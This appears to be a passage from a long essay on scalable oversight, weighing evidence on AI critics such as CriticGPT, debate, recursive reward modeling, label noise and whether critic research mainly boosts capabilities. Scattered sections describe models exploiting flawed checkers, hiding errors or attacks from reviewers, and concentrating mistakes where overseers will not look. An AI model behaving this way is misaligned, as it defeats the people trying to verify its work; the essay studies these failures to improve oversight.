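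The NeurIPS figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two committees that each accept a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong.

Leike also lists exceptions, some of which matter for critics. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to check than honest work. He leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer cannot run it. In the safe-directory task, the labeler confirmed the flaw by running the function, which would be unwise if she suspected the AI of hiding an attack in it.

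It is less obvious how a critic could surpass the labelers who train it, since they cannot reward it for finding flaws they will never recognize. Saunders and colleagues answer with a thought experiment about a common security vulnerability that no human has discovered. Labelers will mark programs with this vulnerability as secure, and a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same. But a model trained to predict which critiques people would confirm might predict that they would confirm this vulnerability if someone explained it. A critic trained on those predictions could then point out a flaw that appears in none of the labels.

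CriticGPT gives this idea some support because it caught many more inserted bugs than contractors from the pool that had trained it. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without CriticGPT's training would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match it on these bugs. However, ordinary ChatGPT also caught more inserted bugs than the contractors, so part of CriticGPT's advantage over people came from the underlying model's existing abilities.

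No comparable evidence shows that a critic can find every serious flaw. Leike and colleagues warned that if an evaluation leaves out one aspect of a task, training may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggested having one AI propose how to divide up an evaluation and another look for anything the first had left out.

### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, to show how much help could expand the range of questions a judge can answer. They model the human judge as a program, H, that answers true or false. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. The AI systems that help H have unlimited computing power.

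Without help, H can settle the problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. With one piece of evidence to check, H can settle the problems in NP. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. This can take exponentially long with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, which is a formal counterpart of the claim that checking is easier than finding.

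Further help takes H beyond NP. In the table, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| What the judge receives | What must be true | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P |
| An answer or other evidence, x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| An answer, x, and one objection, y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A debate whose length can grow with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

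Ordinary RLHF corresponds to the row for NP, since the model proposes an answer and the labeler checks it. Adding a single critique corresponds to Σ₂P, since the model proposes an answer, the critic looks for an objection, and the answer passes only if no possible objection succeeds. Researchers generally believe that Σ₂P is larger than NP, so in theory a critic lets the same labeler settle questions she could not settle from the answer alone.

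This comparison assumes that the critic finds a successful objection whenever one exists, and that the judge can evaluate each objection without more help. In the vacation debate, the judge needed a reply to see that the passport objection to Bali failed, but CriticGPT's procedure doesn't include replies.

Each extra round lets the judge settle questions that depend on a longer chain of objections and replies. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

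Irving and colleagues illustrate the difference with prime numbers. Suppose an AI states how many numbers of up to 100 digits are prime. A critic that only called the total wrong would give the judge nothing she could check. In a debate, the first AI must also state the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. They then split that half the same way. After about 330 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

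Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". People make mistakes that H does not, and real AI systems do not always find the best possible argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. Their *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited time to compute. This guarantee covers only problems that fit the paper's formal rules. In other debates, a dishonest side may hide its error where an honest opponent cannot find it.

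In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested a simple two-step debate on pairs of honest and misleading summaries. Their model wrote several critiques of each summary and predicted how helpful people would find each critique. The researchers used the highest prediction as a measure of how flawed the summary was. Generating more critiques made this measure better at identifying the honest summary, but it never did as well as the model's direct estimate of whether a summary had flaws.

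The team concluded that this form of debate would probably work less well than ordinary RLHF on the task. They cautioned that the predictions may have favored trivial complaints over severe ones, and that the method might do better where labelers make systematic mistakes instead of careless ones.

### Oversight as a matter of degree

Critics can also count as scalable oversight without the induction, if the main problem is limited human time. Shlegeris (2024), a co-author of the 2018 amplification paper, argues for this view in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. Shlegeris focuses on the situation where people could understand any single action an AI takes, given enough time, but there are too many actions to investigate. Shlegeris considers this more central than the situation researchers usually picture, where no human could understand the AI's actions.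 Scalable oversight then means getting better judgments for the same amount of human time.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 changes to a company's code each week, and the company can pay for 1,000 hours of expert review. That leaves six minutes per change. If an expert needs an hour to find a hidden security hole, she will almost never find it under this budget, although she has the skill to. If a critic points her to the right lines and cuts the work to five minutes, she can find it in the time she has.

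On a fixed budget, there is little difference between work people cannot judge and work they judge badly. This view is close to the original 2016 meaning of scalable oversight. Shlegeris also thinks it fits the systems that matter most, because he expects much of the risk from AI to come from early powerful models that are not much smarter than people. A project that spent its entire budget examining one dangerous action by such a model would probably recognize the danger, but it could easily miss it in the time it can spare for each action.

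On this view, how much critics matter depends on how many labels training requires. Shlegeris suggests that larger models may learn from fewer examples. If so, developers might do best to collect far fewer labels and spend much more on each. A labeler might then have hours for a single rating. The extra time would help her find more flaws on her own, but it would also let her check a critic's more difficult claims.

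A related view is that oversight improves when a reward signal can withstand more optimization. Training raises the reward model's score, and at first the answers improve too. Eventually the model finds answers that score well because the reward model is wrong about them, and further training makes the answers worse. A better reward signal delays that point, as the critic did in Google DeepMind's math experiment.

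Some researchers have defended RLHF itself on these grounds. They say that a reward learned from human feedback withstands more optimization than earlier, hand-written rewards, and that AI assistance and debate should raise the limit further. Others object that methods that work through small increases in difficulty often fail over larger ones. Both sides can accept that critics raise the limit but disagree about whether it will ever be high enough.

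In his 2022 essay, Leike sets a fairly modest goal for recursive reward modeling. He accepts that it will not keep working indefinitely, but wants it to work long enough to supervise an AI that does alignment research, meaning research on how to make AI systems act as people intend. That AI would help develop the methods for its successors. It would not have to report every flaw it knows about, provided people had some other way to find the rest. People would discard any of its work that they could not evaluate rigorously. The plan therefore still depends on people being able to judge alignment research, which Leike believes is easier than producing it.

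### Errors that pass from one round to the next

Even if every critic helps its judge, mistakes could build up over several rounds. A labeler who accepts a hallucinated flaw rewards the critic for inventing it. The next critic may then report more such flaws, or make them more convincing, and the labeler will rely on that critic when she rates harder work. She may also never learn about flaws that she and the critic both missed.

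A simple model shows what the argument needs. Let e(k) be the share of ratings that are wrong in round k, and suppose that

e(k + 1) = a × e(k) + b.

Here b is the share of new errors in each round, and a describes how strongly old errors affect the next round. If b is 2% and a is 0.5, an error rate that starts at 2% rises to 3% and then 3.5%, and never exceeds 4%. If a is 1.5, it rises to 5%, then 9.5%, and reaches 16% by the fourth round. The induction can tolerate some errors in every round, but a has to stay below one.

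The CriticGPT experiments cover only one round, so they can't be used to estimate how much mistakes grow or shrink from one round to the next. To make small mistakes disappear over successive rounds, Leike and colleagues suggested combining several assistants or training some of them to look for the others' errors.

OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalization gives some reason for concern. As Leike describes in his 2024 talk, the team trained a large language model on labels from a smaller, less accurate one. The large model clearly outperformed the smaller one on a range of standard language tasks, but did only slightly better on reward modeling, where the task is to predict which answers people prefer. If critics and reward models behave the same way, they will copy many of their judges' errors instead of correcting them. Leike treats this as an analogy, since people differ from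 small models. He also takes it as evidence that ordinary RLHF will stop working once models are smarter than their labelers, which is a reason to want critics.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI, and estimates how the overseer's chance of success depends on the abilities of both. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, the overseer succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and 10% of the time in code auditing. These rates depend on how unequal the players are and come from games between AI systems, so they do not predict how well people with critics would do. But a chain of critics needs a high success rate in every round. Even a 90% rate would leave only a 59% chance of getting through five rounds without a failure.

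Leike's main safeguard is to keep checking the assistants directly. In the 2022 essay, he wants people to evaluate each assistance task separately before evaluating the larger task with the assistants' help. In the 2024 talk, he adds that researchers can insert known flaws into an AI's work and see whether the judge finds them, which would help measure the error rate in each round. This works only if the inserted flaws resemble those that AI systems really produce, which Leike says is hard to achieve.

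Direct checks also become harder as the assistants do more of the work. Leike, Wu and Yeh, in OpenAI's announcement of the summarization critics, write that the long-run aim is for assistants to do all the cognitive labor of evaluation, so that people can focus on stating their preferences. By then the labeler would need good reasons to trust the assistants. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* objects that this creates a "chicken-and-egg" problem, since the overseer needs a trustworthy AI in order to produce one. The induction avoids this problem only if people can verify the first critic without help and each later critic with the help of critics they have already verified.

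### Flaws that nobody can confirm

The induction also stops at any task where the labeler cannot confirm the important flaws, because the next critic cannot learn from the labeler's ratings which objections to make.

Leike replies that a critic can still point out that evidence is missing. He imagines an AI that writes a program whose correctness depends on a large number being prime. The AI has a reliable intuition that the number is prime but offers no proof. The labeler cannot confirm the possible flaw, that the number is not prime, but she can confirm that the proof is missing once the critic points this out. She then rejects the program for lacking a proof, whether the AI was right or was trying to sneak in a bug.

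The rule's drawback is that people must discard good work whenever the AI cannot explain it. Leike discusses an AI that predicts biological processes very accurately but struggles to explain its predictions. If it designs a drug, nobody can tell from the design whether the drug is safe, even with AI help. Human trials would reveal some dangers but might miss side effects that take many years to appear. Recursive reward modeling cannot supervise this task well, and if no other method can, people have to do the work themselves.

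Leike expected such cases to matter less for alignment research, where a project could accept slower or more expensive work if the work could be checked. He also pointed out that the 2022 summarization critics left out surprisingly little of what their model could detect, although the gap did not shrink as models grew. The summarization results are weak evidence about harder tasks.

To reject work that lacks evidence, people must also be able to recognize good evidence. A labeler can see that a proof is missing, but she may not notice that a long and technical proof is wrong. If she approves it, training will reward the appearance of evidence. Another critic could check the proof for her, but then she must be able to confirm that critic's claims.

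### Whether one step supports the next

McAleese and colleagues call critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modeling. They do not know when a further step would be appropriate or whether critique can support one effectively.

The team twice updated the critic that contractors used to test the bugs they inserted, which gave the training process something like a second round. Earlier critics therefore helped produce harder training examples for later ones. But the earlier critics did not help people judge those examples, because the contractors already knew which bug they had inserted. The induction requires a critic that helps people rate critiques when they do not already know the answer.

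Defenders reply that people build complex methods in small steps. Christiano, who helped develop both RLHF and amplification, has defended his work on RLHF by arguing that researchers often dismiss a plan as too complicated when they have little experience making such plans work, and that most practical difficulties shrink once people start building and testing. Debate and recursive reward modeling both need a way to learn from expensive human judgments, and RLHF provides it. Leike similarly argues that once researchers have a system that barely works and a way to measure improvement, they can make progress through many small changes.

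This is a good reply to the charge that recursive reward modeling is too complicated to attempt. OpenAI learned practical lessons from its critics, such as how to use inserted bugs to make ratings of critiques more consistent. The reply is weaker against the possibility that errors grow from round to round, because that growth may not be visible in the first round.

Saunders and colleagues, who saw their experiment as a way to reduce the risk in a two-step version of recursive reward modeling, had already suggested training critics to help people evaluate other critics as a next step. A labeler who could not tell whether CriticGPT's objection to a program was true would read a second model's comments on that objection before rating it. Researchers could test this on programs with known bugs, without telling labelers what the bugs were, and see whether the critic trained on the labelers' ratings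 found more real bugs than the previous critic.

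## The case that critics only make ordinary labels more accurate

The case for critics rests for now on what a single round achieved, because no one has yet shown that one round of critics can support the next. In that round, people rated short pieces of work that someone with enough time and knowledge could have judged alone. A skeptic can argue that the critics saved these people attention and supplied some expertise, which would make ordinary RLHF more accurate without extending what humans can judge.

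This argument is mostly implicit in the literature. No prominent researcher appears to have made it about CriticGPT by name, and its best support comes from limitations that OpenAI's teams acknowledged. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* comes closest to making it. It supports using AI-assisted judgment on tasks that people already feel competent to judge, but as a recommendation rather than a verdict on OpenAI's experiments.

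### What the tasks demanded of people

Saunders and colleagues concede that summarization "isn't actually a hard task for human labelers" and warn that their positive results might not carry over to harder tasks. They set no time limit and told labelers to take long enough to find every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. Unaided labelers still missed nearly three quarters of the planted flaws, so the critic seems mainly to have made up for inattention.

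The code that contractors reviewed in 2024 was harder, but they rarely thought it was too hard for them to review. They could decline any task but declined only 4%, usually because the task was broken or not in English. McAleese and colleagues also think it "surely possible" to find people who would outperform their models. When contractors compared critiques, they had a description of the known bug, which no one would have for work that humans cannot judge.

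In both experiments, someone already understood each known flaw, because they had planted it or caught it in an earlier review. Researchers need such flaws to tell whether a critic is right. But tests built on them could not have shown a critic extending human judgment to flaws that no person could find.

### How random errors raise the number of labels

If a critic only corrects occasional lapses, developers could get the same benefit by collecting more ratings. A short calculation shows how many more.

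Suppose that a share p of labelers would prefer answer A to answer B if nobody made mistakes, and that a random mistake reverses each label with probability e. A label then favors A either because the labeler preferred A and made no mistake, or because she preferred B and did. The share of labels that favor A is therefore

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e,

which rearranges to

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

If labelers make random errors at a rate e below one half, the majority's margin shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, but the majority still favors the same answer. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on training with unreliable preferences, calls random errors the standard assumption. RLHF has allowed for them from early on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumed a 10% chance that a labeler answers at random. Half of those random answers would be right by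 luck, so e is 5%.

A smaller majority takes more labels to detect. With n labels and a fairly close vote, the standard error of the observed share is about 1/(2√n). If developers want the majority to be at least two standard errors away from a tie, they need about 1/(q − ½)² labels. The number therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2e)². If 60% of labelers would prefer A without mistakes, the figures are:

| Random error rate, e | Share of labels favoring A | Labels needed | Multiple of the error-free number |
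|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100 | 1.00 |
| 15% | 57% | 204 | 2.04 |
| 25% | 55% | 400 | 4.00 |

A critic that cut random errors from 25% to 15% would roughly halve the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy. A developer could reach the same accuracy without a critic by paying for about twice as many labels. In practice nobody rates one pair 400 times, but a reward model learns from many similar pairs, so random errors can average out across them.

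Error rates in this range are plausible. In *RLTHF*, the preferences of a reward model trained on human labels differed from 25% of the labels in one widely used preference dataset and 20% in another. Reversing those labels led to better models, which suggests that many of the labels were wrong. Labelers in the 2022 critique experiments agreed with one another about 75% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and labelers erred independently at rate e, they would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 75% agreement implies an error rate of about 15%.

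Experiments broadly confirm that more data can make up for random errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled one. The network still identified more than 90% of new digits, though it needed a larger dataset. Each of the ten digits received about ten of the 100 random labels, so the correct digit had about eleven labels in total, slightly more than any other digit.

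Research on preferences suggests the same. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) randomly flipped labels in several preference datasets and found that reward models were fairly robust to it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from the error-free ones. The scaling trend was the same as with clean labels, although the paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. Developers may also be able to correct for random errors without a critic. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) adjusts the training formula to cancel the average effect of random flips.

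Random errors can sometimes do harm, though. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of training with automatic checkers in place of human raters. In one, reversing the checker's verdicts on 40% of the training questions only lowered a model's score on a math test from 76% to 72%. But another model's performance collapsed when 30% were reversed. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human labelers, had to include variation such as randomly flipped labels to reproduce the decline in answer quality caused by too much training against a reward model. A critic that removes random errors could therefore give a developer with a fixed budget a better model as well as a cheaper one.

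### Errors that most labelers share

The calculation changes when labelers make the same mistake. In the safe-directory task, suppose that 90% of labelers overlook the prefix check and prefer the neater, insecure function. Then e is 90% for this comparison and 1 − 2e is −0.8, which is negative because most labelers prefer the wrong answer. A majority vote of five labelers would be wrong 99% of the time, compared with about 10% if their errors were random and each labeler had a 25% error rate.

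Such errors are easy to overlook in summary statistics. If comparisons like this one make up 5% of the data, they add only 4.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. Labelers also agree on these wrong labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that errors in labels can distort later results even when accuracy and agreement are high.

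Mallen and Belrose (2024) provide some evidence that quantity cannot always replace quality in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained language models on accurate labels, weaker labels from a small AI model, or both, and assumed that one accurate label cost as much as ten weak ones. Buying only weak labels worked best when the budget could cover at most 64 accurate labels, buying only accurate labels worked best when it could cover 1,024 or more, and a mixture worked best in between.

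A likely explanation for this is that the small model made consistent mistakes, which more of its labels could not correct. If its errors had all been random, then by the formula above, ten weak labels would have been worth more than one accurate label at any budget, provided that their error rate was below about 34%.

Training can make a shared error much more damaging, because the model can learn to produce whatever triggers it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers altered a checker to accept wrong answers containing the word "python". A model trained with this checker had 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for one trained with an unaltered checker. When the checker made the mistake only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Consistent errors that the model could not trigger did less damage. Human labelers differ from a programmed rule, but a model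 can also easily learn to write prefix checks more often.

Optimization can also concentrate a model's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues about AI systems that do safety research. The average error rate on the model's current answers may therefore understate the problem later in training.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that an overseer can deal with random error by asking people more often, but has to ask different questions to get around systematic error. A critic's comment can change the question from "Which function is better?" to "Does this function open a file in /safedir_backup?", which a labeler can answer by running it.

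This distinction suggests testing the skeptics' argument by checking which kind of error critics reduced. If the errors were random, more labels could also have reduced them. But if critics revealed flaws that nearly all labelers miss, more labels would have made the wrong result look more certain, and skeptics would have to name some other substitute for the critic.

### Which kind of error the critics reduced

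The published results do not settle the question. Saunders and colleagues mention the difference between systematic and independent misses, but they gave each misleading summary to only one reviewer without the critic and one with it. Their results therefore don't show whether a second unaided reviewer would have missed the same flaws.

If reviewers miss flaws independently of each other, the critic helped one reviewer about as much as a second unaided reviewer would have. One unaided reviewer found 27% of the planted flaws, so two together would have found about 47% (1 − 0.73²). One reviewer with the critic found 45%.

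The effect on ratings depends on what labelers do when they miss a flaw. Suppose a labeler compares a flawed summary with a sound one and finds the flaw with probability f. If she chooses at random when she misses it, her error rate e is (1 − f)/2. Then 1 − 2e equals f, and the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/f². Raising f from 27% to 45% would therefore have the same effect as collecting about 2.8 times as many labels.

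But a misleading summary may look better than the sound one. If every labeler who misses the flaw prefers the flawed summary, the sound one gets 27% of the votes without the critic and 45% with it. It loses either way, and more labels would only make that result more certain. The critic would still reduce the harm by cutting the flawed summary's lead in reward-model score from about 1.0 points to 0.2, which no number of unaided labels could do.

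The 2024 results are also mixed. The naturally occurring bugs fit the skeptical account fairly well, because an ordinary labeler had already caught each one without a critic. One result from the "flawless" training data also fits. A second contractor working without a critic marked down 6% of the answers, so the contractors evidently did not all overlook the same things.

The contractors' gaps in expertise suggest that they share errors. If few people in the pool know a particular Python library, most of them will miss the same bug. The safe-directory task may be another example, since most of the unaided programmers in the experiment by Perry and colleagues did not write a secure function. Reviewing code differs from writing it, but many of those programmers would probably have missed the flaw in someone else's code too.

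A fairly simple experiment could separate the two kinds of error. Researchers would give each flawed answer to ten unaided labelers and count how many found the flaw. If each labeler had an independent 27% chance of finding each flaw, all ten would miss about 4% of the flaws. If they all found the same 27% and missed the rest, all ten would miss 73%. Researchers could then check whether the critic helped with the flaws that all ten missed. Neither OpenAI paper reports such a count.

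### More time, closer review and better tools

The skeptical argument still holds despite shared errors if something simpler than a critic would also have revealed the flaws. The most obvious alternative is to give reviewers more time, but the contractors who reviewed code already spent about 50 minutes on each piece. An extra hour might not have helped someone who had stopped looking or did not know the library.

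A second human reviewer might have helped more than the critic did. McAleese and colleagues list short reviews first among the reasons for missed bugs, and a second reviewer could add comments that the first left out. In the 2022 trial in which labelers chose between two summaries, only critiques written by people clearly improved accuracy.

Tools can sometimes settle a question without anyone's opinion. In the programming competition trial, where critics did not help significantly, labelers would not have needed a critic if they had been given the researchers' automated tests. Tools can also help AI labelers. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a system that lets an AI labeler search the web or run code before it chooses between two answers.

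Tests also have gaps, however. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found a known-incorrect change that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair problems. A test suite for the safe-directory function would have the same weakness if its author had not thought of symlinks. Someone has to think of the flaw before writing the missing test, and a critic could suggest it.

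Running code also doesn't settle many comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzed BigCodeArena, a platform where people compare code from two models and can run both versions. In 41% of the pairs, preferences were so close to tied that a reliable verdict would take more than 300 judgments. The figure for Chatbot Arena, which covers general conversation, was 17.6%. The paper attributes this to people also caring about qualities such as readability and efficiency, which running the code does not fully reveal.

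### Whether hiring experts would be enough

Defenders of critics can reply that the labelers' limits were real. Developers train models on ratings from the people they employ, who have limited time and do not know every library. If those people approve insecure code, the model learns to write it, even if a security engineer would have objected. Shlegeris's argument in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* supports this reply, because he counts work as hard to oversee when checking it properly costs too much. Mallen and Belrose similarly define scalable oversight as reducing the cost of high-quality supervision. By that definition, a critic that halves the number of labels needed provides scalable oversight even if it reveals only flaws that people could have found without it.

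Skeptics answer that a company can hire different reviewers. A reviewer who knows the library will not make the mistake that the rest of the pool shares, and several such reviewers can correct one another's lapses. If spending more on reviewers would solve the problem, the critic is a way to save money. That is valuable, but it gives little reason to expect critics to keep working once even experts start to fail.

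Experts are scarce, though, and hiring them does not always produce a clear answer. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined how mental health experts rated AI answers. The experts' agreement on how well the answers handled boundaries was only 0.087, where 1 is perfect, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Averaging their ratings would produce labels that matched no expert's judgment. A critic might not help much either, since Saunders and colleagues doubt that critiques make sense as a training signal where labelers have different preferences.

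The supply of human labor is also limited. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* predicts that all available human labor will be too little for robust alignment, even on simpler tasks. It attributes to many researchers the opposing view that the number of labels is not a serious obstacle, because in the limit "we just pay everyone to provide feedback". It proposes making models learn more from each label, but critics could also help if they let each expert review more work.

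Hiring experts would remove much of the error that OpenAI's critics are known to have reduced. The contractors were not specialists chosen for each task, and neither experiment compared the critic with a panel of specialists who had ample time and the right tools. If a critic found serious flaws that such a panel had missed but could then confirm, it would be much harder to dismiss the critic as a cheaper source of ordinary labels.

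## The case that critic research mainly makes AI more capable

If a critic makes accurate labels cheaper, a developer can use the savings to build a better model. Some people who worry about AI risks therefore object to this research even when it works. They think it brings powerful AI closer while doing little to help people control it.

Critics could make AI more capable in several ways. More accurate ratings could make a chatbot more useful, which attracts customers and investors. A model could use critiques of its own answers to improve them. A developer could also use a trained critic instead of labelers to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. The argument about investment began as a dispute over RLHF itself, while most of the experiments concern revised answers and automatic rewards.

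### How much RLHF sped up AI development

In early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Paul Christiano defended the RLHF work he had done at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. One complaint was that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano thought this effect was small. He argued that RLHF did not yet matter much to AI companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that by the time it did matter, other people would have developed it anyway. He also pointed out that safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up.

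Oliver Habryka, who helps run an online forum on AI alignment, disagreed. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which he considered equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

Christiano found the $10 billion figure unreasonable until he learned how broadly Habryka defined investment. Habryka put the total for 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what companies such as Google spent internally, so $10 billion was only 2–5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept that. They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result:

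| What caused the speed-up | Whose estimate | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| A 2–5% increase in total AI investment | Christiano | One to two weeks |
| The same increase for a single year | Christiano | Less than a week |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | One to four weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

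Habryka's estimate is higher partly because he expected the new money to go more directly toward general-purpose AI than most AI spending does. He guessed that each dollar would have three to five times the usual effect. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, and he worried that more competitors would make regulation harder. All these figures are personal guesses.

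Much of the disagreement was about what would have happened without RLHF. Habryka noted that no other lab had set up RLHF since GPT-3 except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was an easy-to-use chatbot released when the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and that people would have noticed by GPT-4's release at the latest.

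The chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February 2023 was a partial test of whether a product could be viable without RLHF. It was sometimes hostile to users, and outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF did not produce a viable product. But Microsoft may have trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

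Another participant in the discussion argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had done no harm but also no good. Christiano replied that by developing RLHF before it had much commercial value, researchers could start early on the harder problems that come after it. The early work could therefore help safety research more than it helped business.

### Which of these arguments apply to critics

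The argument that someone else would have done the work anyway is stronger for critics than for RLHF. A company that sells a coding assistant has an obvious reason to build a model that finds bugs, and groups at Meta, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since trained critics to improve models' reasoning or their reward signals. This reduces both the blame that safety researchers deserve for speeding up AI and the credit they can claim for inventing critics.

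Christiano's point about timing is weaker here. He acknowledged that methods beyond RLHF, such as debate, had not worked well on models of GPT-3's generation, so researchers could have waited for better models. He had expected these methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Saunders and colleagues believed in 2022 that models had only recently become large enough to critique realistic work. Safety researchers therefore had less chance to get far ahead of commercial demand.

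Habryka's $10 billion figure does not apply to critics either. ChatGPT introduced many people to language models, whereas a critic improves one step in an existing training process. Customers may notice that a chatbot writes fewer bugs, but they never see the critic. A critic's effect on investment is therefore probably much smaller than ChatGPT's.

Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have been a mistake, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would then have been more sudden once they realized what it could do. He thought safety researchers would do most of their useful work on systems close to being dangerous, so a slow start followed by a rush would help them little. This defense applies poorly to CriticGPT, because by 2024 the public had already seen from ChatGPT what language models could do.

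Christiano said that work on improving RLHF is not automatically alignment research or necessarily good on balance, and that researchers need to explain which important failure it addresses. One kind of work he supported was training AI to answer correctly where human overseers cannot easily judge the results and no other feedback exists, for instance by giving the overseers better tools. A critic for such tasks would qualify. But if critics only correct careless errors on work that people can already check, this justification does not apply, and the critics only improve the product.

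### Revising answers with critiques

Critiques make a model more capable most directly when the model reads them and revises its answer. Saunders and colleagues tested this on summaries. In the Minecraft example, the revised summary keeps the medieval kingdom but places it in the video game.

For comparison, the model also revised summaries without a critique. Both kinds of revision improved the summaries of larger models but had little or no effect on those of smaller ones. Revising with a critique seemed to work better only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it expected people to find most helpful. The model seemed to do better still when it used the computing power for the extra critiques to write several direct revisions instead and kept the best. In 2022, critiques were therefore not a particularly efficient way to improve answers.

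*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to critique another model's solutions to math problems. The researchers first taught the solver to revise its work in response to critiques. They then stopped training the solver and trained only the critic, so any further gains had to come from the critic.

When Xi and colleagues rewarded the critic for correct revised answers, it became too cautious and left many wrong answers unchanged. They also tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, but this made the critic too aggressive, and it spoiled more correct answers. The critic did not learn to tell right answers from wrong ones reliably under either reward.

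The solution was to train the critic in two stages. In the first, it earned a reward for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. In the second, the reward was

reward = revised answer correct + 0.2 × critic's verdict correct,

where each item counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a solver with seven billion parameters. The untrained critic had learned from example critiques but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

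| Math test | No critic | Critic before reinforcement learning | Critic after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7 | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | 75.7 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| AQuA | 63.4 | 59.5 | 65.8 |
| Average | 61.6 | 63.4 | 70.6 |

The fully trained critic raised average accuracy by nine percentage points, and most of that gain came from reinforcement learning. It also raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points on two math tests it had not trained on. Writing an answer, a critique and a revision used computation more efficiently than writing three separate answers and taking a majority vote.

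Xi and colleagues present their critics as an effective method of scalable oversight, although no human judged anything in the main experiments and the critic learned from problems with known answers. People who suspect that "scalable oversight" is a respectable name for capability research could reasonably cite this paper.

A critic may not need to be as capable as the model it criticizes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* by Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), a small model comments on a larger model's answers, and the larger model then revises them. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the larger model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On a set of difficult science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

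Some of this gain probably came from having a second try. When the model had 16 attempts at each IFEval task, at least one attempt succeeded on 77.8% of tasks without revision and on 90.8% with revision using the small model's critiques. Jin and colleagues then reused critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, wherever they could find them, and the success rate was still 88.0%. They did not test revision without any critique.

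Jin and colleagues also trained the larger model to keep the benefit when no critique was available. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and led to a correct revision, then trained the model to respond as if it had seen that critique. Its accuracy on IFEval peaked at 68.7%, up from 61.6%. In a separate experiment, a smaller pair of models rose from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 science questions, but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. The peak scores probably overstate the gains a little, because the researchers chose them using the same test questions.

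The researchers needed the correct answers to decide which critiques to keep, although the small critic did not have to know them. The experiments therefore show that critiques can make a model more capable where correct answers are available, but not that a weak overseer can use critiques to train a stronger model when nobody knows the answers.

### Using a critic as the reward

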